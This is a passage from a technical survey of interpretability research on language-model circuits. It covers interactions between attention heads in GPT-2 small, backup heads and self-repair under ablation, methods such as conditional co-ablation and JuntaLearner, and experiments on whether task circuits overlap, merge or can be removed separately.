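| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.85 | −0.83 | +0.02 |

The name movers show what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call backup compensation. Putting a clean head 9.9 into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting 9.9 in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.29, because the head's contribution shrinks when the rest of the model is working. Name mover 9.6 ranks second of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising, where corrupting it improves the answer.

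The induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads matter only when the right components are active elsewhere. Denoising them therefore has almost no effect, while noising them has effects of up to 1.08. The S-inhibition heads behave similarly. The choice of prompt probably contributes to this, because these heads help the model find "Mary", and the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for a later head to find. Restoring one of them there can therefore do little.

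The negative name movers form a third group, called harmful mechanisms. They lower the logit difference in both contexts, but by less when the rest of the model is clean.

Neither noising nor denoising gives a reliable ranking by itself. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads, but not head 9.6. The top 26 by denoising include all three name movers, but only one of those nine. The averages also hide a lot of variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

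### Why ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

The same experiment gives an example of two large groups of heads interacting. In separate runs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads, the other 118 heads, and all 144 heads with values from the corrupted prompt.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
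| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would have an effect of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual effect is 3.68, so the joint interaction is 3.68 − 6.19, or about −2.5. This interaction is the sum of every term in the expansion whose subset includes at least one head from each group.

Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit has already been ablated. These heads therefore help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second. Ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts cannot explain the average.

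Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 on similar sentences. From that starting value, a fall of 3.68 leaves the model with almost no preference between the names, as we would expect if every head has processed a sentence about other people. A fall of 4.75 leaves the difference at about −1.2, which means the model favours "John".

This matters for faithfulness tests, which yield only the 1.44 and cannot reveal that the same heads do the opposite once the circuit is gone. (The 1.44 is larger than the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported, but they used mean ablation, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

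### Where AND and OR stop fitting

The 118 outside heads do not fit the gate picture neatly. Their interaction is negative, like that of an AND gate, but at an AND gate the second ablation has no effect, whereas here it reverses part of the damage. The table below shows the problem in more detail for individual pairs of components. The first two rows come from the indirect-object circuit and the third from the greater-than circuit, for which Vaidyanathan and colleagues used mean ablation and compared the logits of valid and invalid end years.

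| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Joint interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition 8.6 and induction 5.5 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| S-inhibition 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 | 1.21 | −1.25 | 0.60 | +0.63 |
| MLP layers 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.11 | +0.22 |

Heads 8.6 and 5.5 partly fit the AND description. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, relies on information from head 5.5, an induction head, so ablating both has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the combined effect is still 1.79, well above the 1.21 for ablating 8.6 alone, so much of it is additive. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate-token or previous-token head have negative interactions, ranging from −0.50 to almost zero. The heads in these pairs depend on one another to very different degrees, which a label of AND or ADDER would not show.

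The two positive interactions have different causes. MLP layers 1 and 2 overlap in function, so each matters more once the other is gone, as at an OR gate. Head 10.7 instead depends on head 8.6, as at an AND gate. Head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score, and it does about half as much harm without 8.6. Ablating 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 after 8.6 is gone. Because 10.7's effect is harmful, this dependence makes the interaction positive instead of negative. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover follow this pattern. A positive interaction is therefore not enough to show that two components back each other up.

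A single head's context interaction is even less informative about such relationships, because it treats everything else in the model as a single group. Induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have positive context interactions, yet their joint interactions with 8.6 have opposite signs. A negative context interaction also doesn't identify the backup heads that take over from the name movers. Identifying them requires a separate test, such as the one in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026).

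### When interactions are small enough to ignore

Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are linear and additive in logit space, and good evidence supports this as a first approximation. ADDER gates contribute most to the output in Chen and colleagues' circuits, and the position and token signals of the S-inhibition heads combined almost additively.

Components whose effects add up in logits can still appear to interact in probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two names, the right name's logit is 4 below the wrong one's, and two components each raise the difference by 2. The right answer starts at a probability of 2%. Either component alone raises it to 12%, a gain of 10 percentage points, and both together raise it to 50%, a gain of 48. The apparent interaction of 28 points comes entirely from the softmax. A researcher who finds an interaction in probabilities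 should check whether it also appears in logits before looking for a mechanism.

Similar prompts also keep interactions small, but they can hide important components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the indirect-object task, the context interactions and the evidence for the induction heads both nearly vanished. All four induction heads fell out of the top 26 by noising, including 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. A prompt with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so it is a poor test of heads that detect repetition. Small interactions in that experiment mean only that the two rankings agree, and both can omit something important.

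A researcher can check a single component directly by patching it in both directions. Negative name mover 11.10 has a context interaction of 0.02 against an effect of about −0.8, so both directions give nearly the same result. For head 9.9, the results differ almost ninefold. For a set of components, the researcher can ablate the whole set and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. A large gap means that the effects do not simply add, so summing individual scores cannot reliably predict the combined effect. A small gap is weaker evidence of additivity, because positive and negative interaction terms can cancel, and a subset of the components may still interact strongly.

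Finding which components are responsible for a gap is much harder. An exhaustive search would have to cover every subset, so methods such as *Slaying the Hydra* average effects over sets instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using interactions to guide the search rather than trying to eliminate them. They could interpret the interactions in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already grouped its heads by function. Where a function is spread across many components, or one component has several functions, each interaction would mix several relationships and be much harder to interpret.

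## Backup components and self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, every later part of the model recomputes, and the resulting changes can make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. When it happens, ablation understates what the component was doing. This is a problem for anyone who ranks components by ablating them one at a time or wants to switch off a behaviour by removing its circuit.

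### How researchers found self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once. These heads write the answer, so the logit difference should have collapsed, but it fell by only about 5%. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that had a direct effect on the logits once the name movers were gone. They labelled eight of them backup name movers, using a cutoff (an effect of more than 2%) that they called arbitrary, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and write both, one favours the subject ("John"), and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

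In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. A later attention layer often compensated for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from single tasks to ordinary training text and ablated individual heads in several families of models. The basic measurement is a subtraction:

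self-repair = direct effect of the head − actual fall when the head is ablated

If an attention head directly adds 1 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.4, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.6. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across model sizes, but it was incomplete and varied between prompts. It was weak on some, and on others it left the logit higher than before the ablation.

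"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" describes two mechanisms that don't require a backup head. One is the final layer normalisation, which could repair up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and the logit difference is the first entry minus the second. One head writes (2, −2, 0, 0) and everything else adds up to (1, −1, 2, −2). After division by the standard deviation, the logit difference is 2.35, of which the head contributes 1.57. Removing the head also reduces the standard deviation, so the logit difference becomes 1.26. It falls by 1.09 instead of 1.57, although no other component changes its output. The other mechanism is "anti-erasure". Some late neurons suppress an answer that earlier components have written, and they suppress it less when those components write it less strongly.

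This early work established that self-repair is common but didn't provide a general way to find the components responsible. Two papers from 2026 propose general methods for this.

### Two people throw rocks at a bottle

Philosophers of causation call this problem preemption, and *Slaying the Hydra* applies their standard example of it to language models. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. So Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break but made no difference to whether it broke.

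Testing one cause at a time gives the wrong answer for both Suzy and Billy, because the bottle breaks even if only one of them throws. If the name movers correspond to Suzy and the backups to Billy, ablating either group alone should have little effect, which is roughly what happens in GPT-2 small.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a proof that some backups are invisible to a whole class of tests. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant head, both equal to 1. The model's output is:

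output = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here w is the push towards the right answer, and n doesn't appear. When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating either the backup head or the irrelevant head changes nothing. The gradient with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is then zero, as it is for n. The two heads therefore have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and no score built from those three measurements can distinguish them. When q is 0, ablating the backup removes w, while ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

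The proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup. It matters that real backups are only partly dormant, and that a researcher can also measure other things in the intact model, such as where a head attends.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) follows directly from the proof. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u twice, once with S present and once with S removed:

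score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its original probability. This ignores any shift that all the logits share and doesn't require specifying the right answer. Before its size is computed, the change in u's effect is exactly the sum of all the interaction terms that link u to S. With 141 candidate heads and three name movers, measuring this change takes 283 evaluations, while measuring only the pairwise terms would take 567.

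On IOI, with zero ablation and an intact logit difference of 2.57, the basic facts are these:

| Heads ablated | Separate effects summed | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects roughly add within each group but not across the two groups. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, and the interaction between the groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For random sets of the same size, the effects were approximately additive.

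The researchers also measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the right name. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 and the backups 0.57. When the name movers are removed, the backups contribute 1.68. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. The eight labelled backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation among the heads.

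Conditional co-ablation identifies those eight backups with an AUC of 0.941. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. The best attribution method that uses only the intact model scores 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time scores 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after the name movers are ablated scores 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect with and without the name movers. A gradient method that makes the same comparison scores 0.938.

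With 8 backups among 141 candidates, an AUC of 0.941 still leaves room for many false positives. Only four of the top eight heads are labelled backups, and six of the top twenty. Two methods that don't remove anything also do well. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the last position gives an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93. The attention ranking relies on knowing what a name mover does, so it wouldn't transfer to an unfamiliar circuit, but it shows that tests on the intact model can help find these backups.

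Better evidence for the method comes from a control that tested whether removing any three important heads disturbs the model enough to bring out the same backups. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth. With these sets as S, the AUC on new prompts was about 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the name movers, so the backups respond specifically to losing the name movers.

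So the researcher also has to start with a good S. Starting with one name mover is enough (AUC 0.94), but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74.

Layer normalisation does not explain the result either. When the researchers held every normalisation divisor at its original value, the backups kept 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. In this experiment the rescaling mostly added noise from other heads.

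To test whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and froze other heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. Freezing the eight labelled backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. The method's top eight also reduced the circuit's incompleteness, the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. But freezing the heads whose activity tracks the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.97, even though only three of them are labelled backups, so heads outside the labelled set evidently do a lot of the repair.

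The evidence from other models is weaker. The tests covered eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, all on repeated random tokens, with the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. Removing ten more heads chosen by the method did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. However, removing the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage than the method's choices in three of the eight models, and a gradient method that does not use the ablated model did slightly better on average (6.86 times the damage of random removal, against 6.70). Nobody has labelled backups in these models, so the test shows that the method picks heads that matter, but not that those heads are backups. In GPT-2 small, the score's average rank correlation with the repair each head carried was only 0.12 across four kinds of primary set.

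### JuntaLearner

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to already know which heads are primary. JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), is meant to work without that knowledge.

The idea comes from the rock-throwers. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, then the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, and her throw matters again. In a model, a researcher can noise a set of heads M while pinning some later heads W to the values they had on the clean prompt. The pinned heads, called witnesses, cannot take over:

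effect of M = Y(M clean, W clean) − Y(M corrupted, W pinned to clean)

We rarely know which heads to pin, so the method averages over many choices, called witnesses. In GPT-2 small, this changes which group of heads has the larger effect. Under ordinary noising, the backups have an effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaged over witnesses, the name movers have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

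Noising a head and its backup together can also expose them, and JuntaLearner mainly relies on this. It gives each head a number that determines how likely it is to be drawn into a set. At each step it draws several sets, noises each one, and adjusts the numbers to favour the heads in sets that did more damage. The sets shrink over time, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and then 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can contain both a name mover and its backups, while small ones help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them. JuntaLearner then ranks all the heads, and the top ℓ form a circuit of size ℓ.

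Faithfulness is a poor measure of whether such a circuit is necessary, because it never removes the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds two measures. Kill is the damage from noising the circuit, as a fraction of the damage from noising every head:

kill = (Y intact − Y with circuit noised) / (Y intact − Y with all heads noised)

Kill exceeds 1 when noising the circuit does more damage than noising every head. This happened in the knockouts of the IOI circuit by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, where kill would be 1.29. Net is kill, capped at 1, minus the average damage that noising the same heads does to other tasks. A circuit with a kill of 0.90 and an average damage of 0.15 to other tasks has a net score of 0.75.

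The experiments covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The averages below combine circuits of different sizes and give more weight to small ones.

| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
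| Edge attribution patching (a gradient estimate) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (learned by ablating everything outside the circuit) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the faster approximations on kill, but with one setting per model it almost ties with noising heads one at a time, the method that self-repair is supposed to make unreliable. The tuned version does better, but the researchers chose the best-scoring setting separately for each task and measure, which inflates its scores. The more practical gain is speed on the largest model. On the slowest task, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising every head separately took 97.

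Pinning witnesses helped less than the rock-throwing example suggests. Pinning all of them lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it raised net and lowered the other two. One likely reason for the declines is that pinning blocks ordinary computation as well as repair. With the name movers pinned, for example, an S-inhibition head can't redirect their attention and appears to do very little. The standard setting for each model pins no witnesses, so the results in the table's second row come from noising heads in sets.

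### Which heads take over?

Both methods treat the eight labelled backups as a group that takes over for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues (June 2026) tested each one individually and reached a different conclusion. They noised each head alone, then noised it again after noising all three name movers. The difference between the two effects is the head's joint interaction with the name movers.

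| Head | How it behaves | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John", writes against it | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.9 | Writes both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | Writes both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
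| 11.2 | Favours "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change when the name movers are removed. The largest changes are in heads 10.2 and 11.2, neither of which looks like a spare name mover. Head 10.2 writes both names, and head 11.2 works against the right answer in the intact model but supports it once the name movers are removed.

The largest change is in negative name mover 10.7, which isn't on the list. Noising it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. This change of 1.52 is larger than the changes in all eight backups combined. It is consistent with the finding in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that about half of the compensation comes from unlabelled heads.

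The type of ablation may explain the disagreement, since it differs between the studies. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, *Conditional Co-Ablation* used zero ablation, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from prompts with three unrelated names. A zeroed name mover writes nothing, whereas one given values from other prompts still writes a name, but the wrong one. A later head that reacts to a missing name might respond in the first case but not in the second.

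The available checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats its ranking with other replacement values, and the AUC rises slightly, to 0.974 with mean values and 0.961 with values from random prompts. But the replacement values came from other IOI prompts, which all contain a repeated name, so this ablation differs from the one Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared mean ablation with noising on a different task, using MLP layers in the greater-than circuit. The interactions changed in size, by up to about a third where two layers overlapped in function, but none changed sign.

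The studies also measure different things, which probably matters more. Conditional co-ablation scores the change in all the logits, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues look only at the difference between the logits for two names. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect that conditional co-ablation measures lies in that difference. A head can therefore become much more active, and rank high, without doing much to favour "Mary" over "John".

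The results also conflict less than they appear to. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average effect of ablating a labelled backup, measured by logit difference, rises from 0.05 to 0.10 once the name movers are removed. In the table above, the average rises by 0.13. Both studies therefore find that the backups respond as a group, and they would disagree only about individual members. *Conditional Co-Ablation* examines only one name-mover-like head in detail, 10.6, which is also the exception in the table. Its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21.

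The zero-ablation study also includes a second list of dormant heads, chosen only by how each head attends and copies in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list are labelled backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. These heads, chosen for resembling name movers, did respond when the name movers were removed, and they responded more than matched controls. Running both kinds of ablation on the same prompts, and reporting the change in logit difference for every head, would show whether the choice of ablation explains the remaining disagreement.

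### A function or a by-product

A model in normal use never loses an attention head, so it doesn't need backups as insurance. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, would be the obvious reason for a model to learn them anyway, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout.

Several of the mechanisms also look like side effects. Layer normalisation repairs damage only because it divides by a smaller number. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes how head 10.7 works in the intact model: it detects a word that earlier layers are about to copy from the text and lowers its score. If the name movers are gone, the head has less to suppress, so the answer recovers without any part of the model having detected a fault.

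The case for a real function is that the response is graded. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* the researchers scaled the name movers down in steps instead of removing them:

| Reduction in the name movers' output | Logit difference | Average effect of ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The backups already matter more when the name movers are weakened by 25%, and the name movers could easily be that much weaker on some ordinary prompts. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models might work this way because each layer nudges the current prediction towards a better one. Later layers would then correct any error they receive, whether from a difficult sentence or a researcher's ablation, and self-repair would be a normal function that ablation happens to trigger.

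The graded response is consistent with this, but it was measured in altered models. A more direct test would take unaltered prompts on which the name movers are weak and check whether the backups contribute more. The answer might differ from head to head, since self-repair includes both heads that copy "Mary" more strongly when the prediction is uncertain and heads that merely stop suppressing "Mary". The distinction matters less to someone trying to disable a behaviour, because the behaviour survives in either case unless the ablation also covers those heads.

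## Whether circuits for separate tasks can be combined

The experiments so far mostly covered one task at a time. If circuits were modules, like functions in a software library, a model could reuse one for several tasks, and a researcher could combine two or delete one without disturbing the rest. If every task had its own unrelated circuit, researchers would have to explain each of a model's behaviours from scratch.

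### Measuring overlap and transfer

The simplest comparison between two circuits is node overlap, the share of components they have in common. Researchers calculate it in two ways:

intersection over union = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

intersection over minimum = |A ∩ B| / (size of the smaller circuit)

Suppose a circuit of 10 components shares 9 of them with a circuit of 30. The intersection over union is 9/31, or 0.29, but the intersection over minimum is 0.9, because the large circuit contains nearly all of the small one. Big circuits also overlap by chance. Two random halves of a network have an average intersection over union of about one third.

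Cross-task faithfulness compares what two circuits can do by measuring the faithfulness of task A's circuit on task B's prompts. The result can change when the tasks are swapped, because the circuit for a harder task may include everything an easier task needs.

Researchers can combine two circuits by taking their union, which means keeping every component in either circuit and ablating the rest. The union doesn't make the model apply one circuit's function to the other's output, a kind of combination the next section covers. It also can't restore a component that the searches for both circuits missed, such as a redundant input to an OR gate.

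### Names and colours

Early evidence for reuse came from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two seemingly unrelated tasks in GPT-2 Medium, IOI and Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. It always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

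Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The shared heads include duplicate-token, induction and mover heads like those in GPT-2 small. The other seven are three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head used only in IOI, and three "content gatherer" heads used only in Colored Objects. The content gatherers pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

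The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. To repair the circuit, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

This doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. It is better evidence about how the heads connect. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. The same connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore works on two very different kinds of text.

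Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its strategy looked similar to that of IOI, so the 78% overlap is probably far from typical. The IOI circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components in their greater-than circuit and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for recalling capital cities. The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as movers or negative movers on Colored Objects, so a model can reuse a type of head without relying on the same individual heads.

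### Ten ways to edit a string

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks that ought to share parts. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten edits on strings of symbols. Four of the edits take two strings and join them or discard one. The other six take a single string:

| Edit | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
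| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

They found a circuit for each edit by pruning. Every number that an attention or MLP layer outputs gets a mask m between 0 and 1, and the model runs with a blend of the real value and the average one:

m · (real value) + (1 − m) · (average value)

Training adjusts only the masks. It penalises any difference between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and penalises the sum of the masks to keep the circuit small. A temperature setting gradually pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, and the numbers with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

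Each circuit reproduced its own task well, scoring at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that its predictions match the full model's. A circuit's score on another task can overstate how well it performs that task, because different edits often produce the same symbols. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over the whole output because it was copying, but it scored 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap give different answers.

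The overlap results partly support the idea of modules. The copy circuit is the smallest, and the other circuits contain most of it. The repeat circuit can copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit can't repeat. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union of 0.20 to 0.30. Chance could account for some of this overlap, since the largest circuit keeps 39% of the model's activations, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.24. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet they were worse at one another's tasks than many pairs with less overlap. Overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task.

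The unions gave mixed results:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Neither can do it | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% and 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Both do worse than the union | 33% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% and 96% | 45% |

The first row is the most striking because joining two circuits produced an ability that neither had. But the full model had learned to echo in training, so the union recovered an existing ability rather than creating one. The union also keeps more of the network than either circuit does, so some of the gain could come from size alone. The last row is a problem for the idea of modules. Adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit removes nothing that reversing needs, yet accuracy on reversing falls from 96% to 45% because the added parts interfere.

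### From phonemes to syllables

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, tried to prevent this interference and to merge far more circuits. They extracted 39 circuits by pruning HuBERT, a transformer that processes speech. Each circuit detects whether a particular phoneme, one of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, occurs in a recorded syllable. For every pair of vowels, a plain union of the two circuits did substantially worse than running them separately.

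Part of the problem is that some circuits keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit dominates when the two are combined. Wei and colleagues correct for this by scaling each circuit's mask towards the geometric mean of the densities. If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a weight matrix, the geometric mean is 6%, so they multiply the sparse mask by 3 and the dense one by 1/3.

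The other part was interference, which they handle by testing every merge. The procedure goes through the network's matrices from input to output. At each one, it tentatively replaces the circuits' separate masks with their union and checks every phoneme's F1 score, a measure of detection that counts both misses and false alarms. If no score falls more than 0.02 below its original value, the procedure keeps the merge. Otherwise it restores the separate masks for that matrix.

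To merge many circuits, Wei and colleagues join them in pairs, then join the pairs into fours, and so on. The result is a tree that records which matrices each group shares. If a matrix fails the test in a larger group, the smaller groups keep what they had already agreed to share. For 15 vowels this takes 59 checks per matrix, against 119 for adding one vowel at a time, and it also works better:

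| Method | Accuracy at naming the vowel |
|---|---|
| Full HuBERT | 86.4% |
| 15 separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Merged in a balanced tree | 81.8% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% |

The complete system transcribes syllables of one consonant and one vowel. Another circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the merged vowel and consonant modules then identify the two sounds. The system transcribes 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the 39 circuits run separately.

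That is a small loss, but the figure of 99.5% shared components overstates how unified the modules are. A matrix counts towards that figure if any of the phonemes share it, and all of them share only 30.3%. The ability to transcribe syllables comes from the system that Wei and colleagues built around the circuits, not from merging them, since the separate circuits do it slightly better. The experiment does show that dozens of circuits can share many of their components if a procedure checks each merge for damage.

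It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. Phonemes form a short, known list, and detecting one is much like detecting another. Nobody has a comparable list of the elementary parts of language understanding, and circuits in a language model often depend on one another's output. The closest evidence comes from Rai and colleagues, who found a single circuit in a language model for a mixture of arithmetic and object-matching problems. Of that circuit's connections, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% in only the arithmetic circuit, 55% in only the object-matching circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit was therefore drawn almost entirely from the two single-task circuits, and it worked on both tasks, so parts of two circuits can coexist in a language model without much interference.

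### When another task's circuit does the same damage

A module should also be removable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science exam questions. The researchers used a gradient-based estimate of patching to score components on 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

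Li and Subramani then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. The specificity gap is how much a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is ablated, minus how much it falls on average when each of the other five circuits is ablated. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated and 55 points on average when the others are, the gap is 5 points. The researchers repeated the test with single MLP neurons as the units, and with two ways of computing the scores, EAP-IG and RelP.

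| Units | Scoring method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

When circuits were made of whole heads and layers, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating EAP-IG circuits did much more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, so these circuits contained important components, but the components were important across tasks. RelP's circuits were only slightly more damaging than random ones, so the small difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another's is weaker evidence that tasks share important components. The choice of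 method also changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average intersection over union of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

The part of a circuit that isn't shared can still be large. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition shares an average of 20 components with another task's circuit and has 4 of its own, but in Llama-3.2-3B it shares 26 and has 31 of its own. Li and Subramani tested whether these unshared components make a circuit specific to its task by ablating them separately from the shared ones, using stricter circuits whose components appear for every prompt. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the unshared ones hurt other tasks at least about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the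 unshared components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### General parts or coarse units

These results might mean that models reuse general parts. Every task requires recognising words and retrieving information, for instance, and a model that learned such operations once could apply them to new tasks. Alternatively, a whole MLP layer may be too coarse a unit, because two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same layer and both circuits would still contain that layer.

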